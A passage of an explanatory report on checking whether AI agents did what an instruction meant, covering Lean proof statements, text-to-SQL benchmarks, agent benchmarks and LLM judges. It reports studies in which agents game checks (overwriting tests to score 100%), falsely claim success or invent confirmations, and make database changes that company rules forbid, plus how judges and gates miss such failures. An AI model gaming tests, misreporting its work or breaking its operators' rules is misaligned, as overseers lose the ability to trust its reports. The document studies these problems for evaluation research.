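The researchers also withheld the surrounding text from 85 items, which made "cannot tell" the correct verdict. GPT-6 Astra gave that verdict for only 28.2% of them. When it was given one context that supported the translation and another that contradicted it, it judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time. It could apply either interpretation, but without the context it usually failed to report that both were possible. The manager's message poses the same problem. A judge that doesn't know the message's date can't check a condition that mentions February, and these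 results suggest it might well approve the condition anyway.

### Statements that people reviewed beforehand

Misstated problems also appear in the benchmarks that developers use to test AI systems. *claimcheck* reports that the makers of one benchmark for verified programs reviewed its specifications and found that roughly one in ten was too weak and another one in six translated the task poorly. A system that solves a task with such a specification has a valid proof of something other than what the task describes.

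In other cases, the proof covers a smaller result than its label suggests. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, advises readers to run some tests before relying on AI-written code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on a social network, the post counts about 38 results, out of 290 with Lean code, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have concluded that it had.

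The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 avoided this problem. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude, and it has 17 million lines of Lean. Few people will ever read much of it, but the statement it proves takes up two lines and was already in Mathlib. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function ζ, which is closely connected with the prime numbers. In ordinary notation, for every complex number s,

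ζ(s) = 0, s ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} and s ≠ 1 ⟹ the real part of s is 1/2

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes the conditions one at a time to show what each excludes. Without the condition on negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the condition s ≠ 1 came to be included. ζ has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and defines 1/0 as 0, so Mathlib's ζ has an artificial value there. David Loeffler's first version of the Riemann hypothesis didn't exclude that point. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the artificial value had been 0, s = 1 would have been a counterexample, and the formal statement would have been false for a reason that had nothing to do with prime numbers. The value is about −0.977, so s = 1 was not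 a counterexample. Noticing the danger required knowledge of both the mathematics and Lean's conventions, and Buzzard and Ellenberg noticed it long before anyone had a proof to defend.

The reviewers then had to check that Alpöge's proof established this statement. The Lean community's guide *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can name a statement "TheRiemannHypothesis", or redefine the basic operations so that a statement only looks like a famous theorem. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that the proof established exactly this statement. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that the copy of Mathlib in use matched the official one byte for byte,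 which rules out altered definitions.

The earlier review did not cover the release's statements about Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family for which Alpöge also proved the corresponding results. The release used its own wording for these, so someone had to read them afresh. All the statements together came to only about twenty lines. They are short because they use terms that Mathlib defines elsewhere, so a reader is also trusting those definitions.

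Mathematicians have discussed the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 and agree on what it means, so one careful review of a formal version can serve everybody. The manager's message applies once, to six accounts, and nobody reviewed a formal version of it beforehand. A company could still agree in advance on one reviewed condition for "test account" and one for "last month". A program could then check that the agent had used them, much as the volunteers checked the use of Mathlib's definition. The agent would still have to interpret "we", and the agreed conditions would help only if the manager meant those words as the company defines them.

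## Comparing meanings by their results: database queries and agent tasks

A condition such as "has the test flag and dates from February" can also be checked by running it as a program and looking at what it returns, which is quicker than reading it. This is the usual check in *semantic parsing*, the translation of ordinary sentences into expressions that a computer can execute. Much of this research studies systems that translate questions about databases into SQL, the standard language for database queries. For each question in a benchmark, a person has written a *reference query* that the benchmark treats as the correct translation. A program then decides whether the system's query is equivalent to it.

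### From matching text to matching results

The simplest measure requires the two queries to have the same text, so it rejects a correct query that lists its conditions in a different order. Exact set match avoids this by splitting each query into components, such as columns and conditions, and comparing them without regard to order. But it still rejects queries that are built differently but return the same answer.

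*Execution match* disregards the text, runs both queries on a test database and compares the results. BIRD, a benchmark with questions about schools, hospitals, sport and other subjects, uses it in the following form. Let P be the system's query, Q the reference query and D the test database. P passes if, for every row r,

r ∈ P(D) ⟺ r ∈ Q(D)

The comparison ignores the order of the rows and any repeats.

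Execution match can pass a wrong query or fail a correct one, as Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Taming SQL Complexity*. Suppose a user asks for employees who earn more than 50,000. A query that leaves out the salary condition passes if everyone in the test database earns more than that. A correct query can fail if it returns its columns in a different order.

Queries with different meanings can easily return the same result on a small database. For example, each of the four readings of the manager's message can be written as a query that lists the accounts to delete. On a table that holds only A2 and A6, all four queries return A2, so they are equivalent under execution match, including the one that would delete Contest Ltd. If the table also holds A1, A4 and A5, the four queries return four different lists.

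An obvious remedy is to test on several databases, as Ruiqi Zhong, Tao Yu and Dan Klein proposed in 2020 in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*. Their method generates many databases and keeps a small set that can tell the reference query apart from close variants, such as a query with one number changed. The system's query must give the right result on every database in the set. This catches many more errors, but it can still miss a difference that none of the variants represents.

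### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Zeng and colleagues call two queries semantically equivalent if they return the same result on every database with the given tables and columns. No program can decide this for every pair of queries. SQL can express any condition φ that can be stated about a database with "and", "not", "every" and "there is", so one can write a query that returns a row if φ holds and nothing if it doesn't. If no database satisfies φ, this query is equivalent to one that always returns nothing; otherwise it isn't. A program that decided equivalence could therefore decide whether some database satisfies φ. But a database is a finite structure, and Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no program can decide, for every φ, whether some finite structure satisfies it.

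Half of the problem is still manageable. If two queries differ, a search through larger and larger databases will eventually find one on which they give different results. If they don't differ, the search may never end. *Bounded checking* therefore stops at a chosen size K and asks whether

P(D) = Q(D), for every D with at most K rows in each table

*SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to BIRD. The tool uses unknowns to describe all databases of a given size and passes the description to a solver, instead of trying the databases one by one. Suppose one query selects ids greater than 1, another selects ids greater than 2, and the table has one row with the unknown id x. The results differ if only one of the conditions x > 1 and x > 2 is true, so the solver looks for such a value and finds x = 2. Real queries also involve text and dates, so SpotIt represents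 a date as three numbers, with constraints for month lengths and leap years.

SpotIt starts with one row per table and goes up to five. When the solver finds a difference, SpotIt builds the database and runs both queries on it to confirm that the results differ. For each system, more than 93% of the differences passed this test, and finding one took less than four seconds on average. For the manager's accounts, one row would be enough to distinguish any two of the readings. For example, a flagged account that a contractor created on 15 February distinguishes "created in February" from "created in February by the team".

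If the search finishes at every size up to five without finding a difference, it proves that no database with at most five rows per table separates the queries. Larger databases still might. For example, a query for the five largest orders and a query for the six largest return the same rows from any table with at most five rows, but different rows from a larger table. SpotIt also still counts a query as passing if the solver runs out of time or the query uses features the tool can't represent, so some queries that passed have no proof behind them. For BIRD, the tool could represent about 94% to 97% of the pairs it had to check. For Spider 2.0, a benchmark with more complex queries, it could represent only 51% to 61%.

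A difference may also be irrelevant in practice. For example, some of the databases that SpotIt built contain patients born on 1 January in the year 1000. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) notes that a later version of the tool accepts constraints on what a database may contain. A certificate of equivalence that relies on such constraints has to list them as assumptions, since someone could later enter data that breaks them.

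Klopfenstein and colleagues tested ten systems on BIRD's 1,533 development questions. They report that accuracy was 11.3 to 14.2 percentage points lower under SpotIt than under execution match, though the detailed results give a slightly wider range of 10.2 to 14.3 points. Each system lost between 15% and 21% of its execution-match score. The system that ranked first under execution match fell from 71.3% to 57.8%, which put it fourth under SpotIt.

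### When the reference query is wrong

Klopfenstein and colleagues examined the differences that SpotIt had found, and many of these pointed to a mistake by the annotator. The differences therefore don't by themselves show that the ten systems were worse than people had thought.

One question asks for the date of birth of the youngest patient with an abnormal result in an antibody test. The annotator meant to exclude two normal results, recorded as "-" and "+-", and wrote a condition that amounts to "the result is not '-' or '+-'". SQL treats the "+-" after "or" as a separate condition that is always false, so the reference query excludes only "-". The system's query correctly excluded both. On BIRD's database, the two queries return the same date, 28 August 1989. SpotIt built a database with a single patient whose result is "+-", and on that database only the reference query returns a date.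 All ten systems wrote queries that differed from the reference.

Another question asks how many male patients who were tested between 1995 and 1997 and then diagnosed with Behçet's disease did not stay in hospital. Both queries return 2 on BIRD's database, but one counts examinations, so a man examined twice counts twice, while the other counts each man once. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider the question ambiguous, since someone interested in the hospital's workload might want the number of examinations. The words "how many male patients" suggest counting men, but the person who asked could easily say which count they meant.

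The researchers examined 50 randomly chosen queries that SpotIt had separated from the reference, all from the system that had ranked first. The system's query was wrong in 26% of cases and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In more than half, the main problem was the reference query. If this small sample is representative, the system's own mistakes account for only about 3.5 of the 13.5 points it lost. On another 36 questions, all ten systems had passed execution match but differed from the reference under SpotIt. The reference query was faulty in 31 of these, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the systems were wrong in 2.

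A stricter comparison can therefore make a score less accurate. A correct query passed when the test database was too small to expose the annotator's mistake, but it failed once SpotIt found a database that revealed the mistake.

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, measured how common such mistakes are. An AI agent ran queries to check each example and reported any problems it found. Two people independently reviewed each flagged example, and the whole team discussed disagreements. The team also looked for similar errors elsewhere in the same databases and added errors from an earlier audit. The team found errors in 263 of the 498 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%). In Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0, it found errors in 76 of the 121 examples with public reference queries (62.8%).

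| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | A case from BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't fit the question's logic | 77 | 37 | The question excludes the boundary values, but the query includes them |
| The query misreads the data or the tables | 152 | 44 | The query looks up who edited a post instead of who owns it |
| The annotation relies on wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 | The annotator took "K-12" to mean grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten |
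| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | Two tables have a column for the diagnosis |

An example can have several kinds of error, so the columns add up to more than 263 and 76. The headline rates also include questions that were merely unclear, such as about the answer's format, so they overstate how often a reference query was wrong. Jin and Zhu's corrections to a separate random sample of 100 examples from BIRD's development set give a better idea. They corrected 48 examples and changed the reference query in 41 of those. The rate for Spider 2.0-Snow is for the August 2025 version, and the benchmark's makers updated the reference queries that October.

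Jin and Zhu then ran 16 systems on the 100 examples before and after correction. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to a tie for first. The system that had been second fell to eleventh. With only 100 questions, chance can easily reorder systems whose scores are close, but a 19-point rise is harder to attribute to chance.

Some of that rise came from clearer tasks, because the team had also reworded questions and corrected the background information. The better evidence is 12 examples in which only the reference query changed and CHESS went from wrong to right. In 11 of them, the query CHESS had written for the original benchmark already matched the corrected reference. Another system lost points on two examples because it had made the same mistake as the original annotator, which had previously been scored as correct.

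Execution match therefore compares a system's query with one annotator's reading of the question. Even a proof that the two queries agree on every possible database would show only that the system had reproduced that reading. A new instruction usually has no reference query. If the manager's company already had a correct query for the accounts to delete, it would not need the agent to write one.

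Comparing results can still help when no reference exists. Someone can write a query for each plausible reading and run them all on the real data. If the real table contained only A2 and A6, the queries would return the same result. Such a coincidence can hide an error on a test database, but here it would make the ambiguity harmless for this deletion, provided that one of the readings is the manager's. The matching results wouldn't justify saving the query and running it again next month, when the data may have changed.

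### Scoring an agent by the final state

Benchmarks for agents extend execution match from answers to actions. In τ-bench, agents handle customer requests for an airline and a shop, and a program compares the final database with a target state. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends this because it gives "unambiguous success criteria". The verdict is unambiguous in that anyone who repeats the comparison gets the same answer, but someone still had to choose the target state, just as an annotator had to write the reference query.

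A target state is a very narrow specification because it allows only one outcome. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) lists three requirements for such tests. The targets must include every state that a successful agent could reach (completeness, in the terms used earlier for specifications), or the test will reject good work. The comparison must cover parts of the system that the task doesn't concern, or it will miss unwanted side effects. Finally, the target must be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to reach it by doing something trivial.

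τ-bench failed the last requirement. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and the target is an unchanged database. An agent that did nothing at all therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Leaving the database alone is the right action in these tasks, but a customer who gets no reply hasn't received an acceptable service.

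Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them determined success. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, changes to websites after the benchmark's release broke 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks. This made one agent's score on the Chrome tasks 28 percentage points too low.

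Some mistakes are smaller versions of the problem with the manager's message. According to *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), the original answer key for a benchmark of office tasks started "the last N days" one day too early. On 10 March, "the last 30 days" begins on 9 February if today is counted and on 8 February if it isn't. The choice makes no difference to the manager's request, because no account in the table dates from 8 February, but it mattered for a handful of the benchmark's tasks. In ten other tasks, the prompt showed each line break in an email as a code, but the answer key had real line breaks, so an agent that copied the text faithfully failed all ten.

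The recorded verdicts can be wrong even when the target is right. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) took 4,320 archived runs by four agents on 30 tasks, replayed each run's recorded steps on a clean database, and compared the final state with the target. The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. A third party can repeat this procedure for any agent if the company keeps a log of the agent's steps and a copy of the starting database, so it is sensible to require both for a certificate about a database change.

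### Successes that broke the rules

An agent can reach the right final state in a way that the user or the company would refuse. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined this in *Beyond Task Completion*, using τ-bench and three language models: GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. They kept the benchmark's own verdict but added six conditions. The agent had to:

- follow the company's rules,
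- describe those rules correctly,
- take the actions it said it had taken,
- report data accurately,
- respect the customer's stated preferences,
- answer the customer's questions or explain why it couldn't.

The share of successful runs that broke at least one condition ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral-Large-3. In the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded more often than Kimi-K2-Thinking, 68% against 61%. Counting only the runs that met all six conditions, the success rate was 16% for Mistral-Large-3 and 27% for Kimi-K2-Thinking.

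The figures depend on GPT-5's judgements of whether each run, including its own, met the conditions. The researchers checked all 131 successful airline runs that GPT-5 had faulted and confirmed about 94% to 95% of those judgements. This is good evidence that the reported violations are real, but there is less evidence about how many GPT-5 missed.

Many violations are false statements, such as an invented confirmation number or a wrong account of the refund policy. A final-state check can't detect these, because the database may be correct even when the agent has told the customer something false. They clearly matter for compliance, since most customers would object to false information about their booking. Breaches of company rules are less straightforward, because an agent that grants a refund without the required check may have done what the customer meant while violating the company's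 instructions. A certificate therefore has to state whether it covers the customer's instructions or the company's.

Cao and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark. Some tasks had a legitimate solution that the target state excluded. In a few cases, a check written in ordinary language accepted such a solution but the database check rejected it. The program that plays the customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried the action out. Some of these runs counted as successes by accident.

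### Aligning instructions with tests for robots

For robots, the final state is an arrangement of objects. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted 25 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robots. They had to change both the instructions and the success tests to make the two agree.

Some tests required details that the instruction had left open. RoboTwin's test for opening a laptop required the robot to use the same arm as in RoboTwin's demonstration, although the instruction allowed either. In another task, the robot had to put two shoes in a box, and the test required each shoe to be in a particular position, which the instruction didn't specify. The revised tests accept either arm and either arrangement of the shoes.

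Other tests were too permissive. In one task, the robot had to put bread into a skillet. The original test checked the bread's height and could accept bread that the robot was still holding above the skillet. The revised test requires the bread to be correctly positioned relative to the skillet and released by both grippers. For lifting a pot, Lyu and colleagues changed the instruction instead of the test, adding that the pot must be kept level.

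RoboTwin also recorded a success as soon as its condition held, even if the robot undid the result a moment later. Lyu and colleagues check 21 of the tasks at the end of the run. The other four involve events that may leave no trace in the final scene, such as ringing a bell or striking a block with a hammer, so the test checks for the event during the run. A checker for software agents may also need a record of the run, for instance to confirm that a customer received a warning.

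A robot could pass even a perfect test of the scene without responding to the instruction. In *STAGE*, Jin, Liang and Shen (2026) kept the scene and the robot's position fixed and changed only the object named in the instruction, for example from a black bowl to a ramekin. They counted a change in the robot's next movement only if it was larger than 95% of the changes produced by rewording alone. By that standard, OpenVLA, an open robot-control model, changed its movement in 6.8% of 600 cases, hardly more than the 5% expected from rewording alone. Another model, Octo, did so in 42.7%.

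If someone asks a robot running OpenVLA for the black bowl and it brings the bowl, it has complied on that occasion, whatever caused its movement. But this success is weak evidence that it would bring the ramekin if asked. To support a claim about future instructions, testers would have to vary the instruction in the same scene and check that the result changes to match.

### What repaired checkers can measure

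Benchmark builders can reasonably reply that faulty checkers should be repaired. Anyone can inspect a result check, correct it and rescore old runs. Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws. One check looked for a certain command in the database log without confirming that the database had executed it, so agents could pass by writing the command anywhere in a query. The repairs cut the benchmark's overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

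Repairing a benchmark also makes it possible to separate progress from measurement error. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), which covers agents that build data pipelines, compares an older model with a newer one on the original benchmark, then scores the newer model on a corrected version. The newer model's change in score between versions shows the effect of the repairs separately from the difference in the two models' abilities. The repairs included removing 30 data columns whose expected values did not follow from any reasonable reading of the task.

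Checking the result is also usually better evidence than the agent's own report. In the robot tests by Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of 75 attempts and claimed success in 3 of those. Claude Opus 5, with the researchers' own control software, failed 38 and claimed success in 13. The hidden checker caught all of these false claims.

However, repair takes a lot of work and is rarely complete. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) recounts the history of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real software faults. Ninety-three developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and discarded 68.3%, often because the tests could reject a valid solution. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder. A year later, another review found that the tests for 26 of the 500 still accepted wrong solutions.

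A checker with an error rate of about 5% is good enough for tracking progress, as long as its errors don't favour particular systems. But a low average error rate doesn't show whether the checker is right about a particular action, which is what a certificate for that action requires. And when someone has just written an instruction, nobody has prepared a checker for it.

Zhang and colleagues try to fill that gap with Veritas, a system in which a language model writes a checking program from the task and the starting state, without seeing a solution. They compared its verdicts with those of the official checkers, after removing tasks on which the official checkers proved unreliable. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.79 on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a computer's command line. Most generated checkers that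 gave a wrong verdict had rejected a correct solution, which is the safer mistake for a certificate. But on τ²-bench, the model also received a statement from the task's author about what the task was meant to test. The manager's message comes with no such statement, so a model writing a checker for it would have to infer whether A5, the contractor's account, should still be in the database at the end.

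## Language models as judges of compliance

If a company has no program to check whether the agent did what the manager's message meant, it can ask a language model. Researchers call a model used this way an *LLM judge*. It accepts any instruction and needs no answer key, so companies can use it to monitor agents at work, where nobody has written down the correct result of each request.

### What a judge receives and returns

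*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple judge for agents that operate a phone. The judge receives the task, followed by the agent's action at each step, in order, and up to 48 screenshots. Under its *rubric*, the written rules for reaching a verdict, it should consider the outcome and not how the agent reached it, give credit when the agent corrected a mistake, and be neither too strict nor too lenient. It returns 1 for success or 0 for failure, a confidence level (high, medium or low) and a one- or two-sentence reason.

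The rubric largely determines what an approval means. Under this rubric, a judge should pass an agent that reached the right result by a procedure the user would have refused. The rubric in *SCOUT* (2026), a safety system for agents that operate computers, forbids the judge from adding requirements that aren't in the instruction, and treats a vague goal such as "clean up" as leaving nothing to check. These rules keep a judge from inventing its own standards. But the manager's message doesn't include a requirement to keep the other accounts, so a judge that applied these rules literally could pass an agent that had deleted all six.

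### Agreement and the share of failures caught

Researchers usually report how often a judge agrees with people. For a certificate, the share of real failures that the judge catches matters more. If 5 of 100 actions fail, a judge that approves all 100 agrees with people 95% of the time but catches none of the failures.

Wang and colleagues collected 931 runs by four agents in 68 phone apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run as a success or a failure, then discussed the runs on which they disagreed. The final labels were 492 successes and 439 failures. The researchers tested 30 judges, combining six methods with five models. Their simple judge with Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate and matched the final label on 90.9% of runs, but it labelled about 67 of the 439 failures as successes.

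| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Successes accepted (%) | Failures rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9 | 96.3 | 85 |
| Judge with marked screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL | 80.1 | 98.2 | 60 |
| Judge that checks sub-goals one by one, GPT-5-mini | 78.1 | 63.8 | 94 |

The last column follows from the other rates that Wang and colleagues report. The judge in the bottom row is one of the least accurate of the 30, but it lets through only 6% of failures, compared with 15% for the most accurate judge. The bottom-row judge would be the better basis for a certificate if someone could deal with the 36% of good runs it rejects.

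Pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of runs, but this figure does not show that the best judge outperforms people. Wang and colleagues compared the judge with a label the students had discussed, whereas they compared each student with another student, and either might be wrong. If all the students made mistakes equally often and independently, 88.4% agreement would mean that each was right about 94% of the time.

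### When the judge can't see the fault

Some other studies found that judges did hardly better than chance. Much of the difference in results comes from what the judges could see, which failures the researchers selected, how capable the models were, and whether anything acted on the verdicts.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk where a script handles refund requests correctly, then inserted one fault at a time, such as the agent paying a refund without first checking that the customer is eligible. The judge, a small open model called Qwen2.5-14B, read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of fault, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, which looks like moderate success.

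However, those four kinds of fault leave the reply unchanged. The judge therefore received the same text for each faulty run as for the correct run it was made from, and it flagged either both or neither. Mohammadi exposes this with a subtraction:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

Δ was 0 for all four kinds. The judge flagged many replies whether or not anything was wrong, including those in 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds.

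When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. When the model saw every step but was asked only about the reply, Δ was 0.69 instead of 1. But the step-checking judge missed 41 of 50 runs in which the reply contained an invented promise. In one, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, though the record showed no cancellation. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with 92% confidence.

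These detection rates come from artificial faults and a small model, so they may not carry over to other systems. The zero detection rate is more general, because no model can tell two identical texts apart. A judge that reads only "I've deleted last month's test accounts" can't determine whether Contest Ltd is still in the database.

### Failures that look like successes

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies *false success*, in which an agent claims to have finished a task it has not finished. The study covers 9,876 runs from τ²-bench and 1,879 from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in email, shopping, payment and similar apps. The judges examined samples of 295 and 200 runs.

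Advani turned each verdict and its stated confidence into a score for how likely the run was to be a failure, and summarised the scores with AUROC. This is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Across combinations of five models and several prompts on τ²-bench, the best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it wasn't shown the agent's closing message. Giving that model the full description of what the task required produced 0.63.

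The comparison included only failures in which the agent claimed success, so judges may be better at detecting failures in general. Advani excluded 753 failures in which the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer to a person, which are much easier to notice. Three of the five judges, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini, were also well behind the best models of 2026. Still, users are likely to miss false successes too, so a certificate is most needed where these judges did worst.

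The best AUROC on AppWorld, 0.54, is hard to interpret. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, and measured how well their answers separated false successes from failures that the agents had reported. The right answer was "no" for every run in both groups, so a judge that rejected them all with equal confidence would have been entirely correct and still scored 0.5.

On τ²-bench, a simple program trained on the words in labelled runs scored 0.83. If people could review only 10% of runs, it would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or vice versa. It can pick out suspicious runs for people to read, but an ordinary-sounding run isn't evidence that the agent complied.

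### A newer judge with the company's rules

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran agents 2,160 times on 90 tasks from τ²-bench. A small judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on only 56.2%, so a judge can be very consistent and still often be wrong.

Im and a colleague then labelled 120 of the runs by hand. In 11 of these, the agent had changed the database when the company's rules required it to refuse, for instance by cancelling a reservation that the customer had no right to cancel. Another 55 runs were entirely correct. Im gave the judges complete records of these runs, with and without the rules.

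| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the rules | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the rules | 0 | 40 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, caught more of the forbidden changes, but without the rules it still approved more than half of them. With the rules, it became so strict that it also rejected most of the fully correct runs. Im concludes that the rules made it stricter without making it more discerning. But its approvals did become better evidence that a run was correct. The two annotators found 53 runs in which the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. Without the rules, Sol approved 19 of these and 44 of the 55 fully correct runs; with them, it approved 2 and 15. A company could use Sol with the rules to certify a few actions and send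 the rest to people to review.

Im recommends a check that needs no model. It compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one occurred. The check caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this was almost guaranteed, because Im counted a change as forbidden only if the benchmark's answer key didn't expect one. It caught 24 of the 53 wrong decisions, while Sol without the rules caught 34. The check takes little compute and is worth having, but someone must first decide which requests call for a change.

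Some of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels. Im and the colleague agreed on 74% of runs when assessing whether agents had followed the company's rules, even after a meeting to align their criteria.

### Verdicts that have no effect

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in a batch of 100 simulated conversations. The automated gate, meant to stop bad versions of the agent, flagged none of the defects.

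In 220 conversations, the judge behind the gate wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs. By a keyword count, 114 of them concerned the basket's contents or the order confirmation. The judge's rubric had scores only for intent, personalisation and "brand voice", and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of the notes had any effect, because the company had set up the gate to respond only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests, so the result of 0 out of 23 doesn't measure what the judge could detect.

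If the gate had acted on every note, however, it might have blocked many good orders. Two people independently checked 80 conversations and found defects in 15 (19%) and 9 (11%) of them, whereas the judge had written a note on 57% of the 220. If the two samples are comparable, many of the notes were false alarms. A certificate that mentions an LLM judge should therefore include the verdict and the rule for acting on it.

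### What a verdict is worth

Suppose that 95% of an agent's actions comply, and that a judge is right 90% of the time about both compliant and non-compliant actions.

| Of 1,000 actions | Judge passes | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 950 comply | 855 | 95 |
| 50 do not comply | 5 | 45 |

Of the 860 actions the judge passes, 5 are wrong, or 0.6%, compared with 5% of all the actions before judging. But 95 of the 140 actions it rejects, or 68%, are fine. The benefit depends on how well the judge catches the failures that actually occur. If it caught only half of them, 2.8% of the passed actions would be wrong.

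A company may also want to know how often its agent fails. It can't simply count rejections, which in this example would suggest a failure rate of 14%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Zhang and colleagues apply it to judges. Let π be the true share of failures, p the share of actions the judge rejects, sₑ the share of failures it rejects and sₚ the share of compliant actions it passes. Rejections come from both kinds of action:

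p = sₑπ + (1 − sₚ)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + sₚ − 1) / (sₑ + sₚ − 1)

With p = 0.14 and both rates at 0.9, π is 0.04 / 0.8, which is the correct 5%.

The correction lets the company estimate that about 50 of the 1,000 actions failed, but it doesn't change any individual verdict. The 140 rejections still include 95 good actions and the 860 approvals still include 5 bad ones, so the correction doesn't help certify a single deletion.

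Even the rate is right only if people have measured sₑ and sₚ on similar actions. Suppose the company believes its judge catches 90% of failures, but the agent has begun to fail in subtler ways and the judge now catches only 50%. The judge then rejects 12% of actions, and the formula gives a failure rate of 2.5%, half the true rate. For the ordering agent's gate, which never rejected a conversation for poor quality, sₑ is 0 and sₚ is 1. The formula's numerator and denominator are then both 0, so no correction is possible.

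### Biases and shared mistakes

Judges that compare two answers may favour whichever comes first (position bias) or whichever is longer (verbosity bias). *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests for both by taking a good answer, damaging a copy and showing the judge the pair in both orders. Some copies are longer only because they repeat sentences. One small model gave the same verdict in both orders for 63% of English pairs and 48% of Swahili pairs. The test used ten original answers per language, so these figures illustrate the method more than they measure judges in general.

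A judge of compliance is usually given one run at a time, so the order of answers can't bias its verdict, but length still might. Advani suspects that judges in the AppWorld test treated long sequences of actions as a sign that the agent had finished.

Mistakes the judge shares with the agent are a greater danger to a certificate. If an agent takes "last month" to mean February, a judge built on the same model will probably do the same, and its approval adds no evidence about what the manager meant. In the example of 1,000 actions, the judge missed 5 of the 50 failures. If it instead shared the agent's misreading in half of the 50 and caught 90% of the rest, it would miss about 28, although tests on other agents' mistakes might still show it to be 90% accurate.

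### Judges that inspect the result

A judge can use tools to open files, query the database or look at the screen, instead of relying on the agent's record. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 516 runs involving web searches, files, databases and office programs. It scored judges by F1, which combines the share of approvals that are right with the share of successes that the judge approves. Access to tools raised the average by 0.13, to 0.72. That is still low, since a judge that approved everything would score 0.67 on a set with equal numbers of successes and failures. To save money, Shi and colleagues gave tools only to GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and stronger models may make better use of them.

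In *VeriCUA* (2026), the judge can use a second model, called a probe, to investigate whatever the record leaves unresolved. The probe's instructions are to inspect only, and not to complete or repair the task. But it works in the live system, and each inspection starts from the state the previous one left, so a certifier would be safer inspecting a copy.

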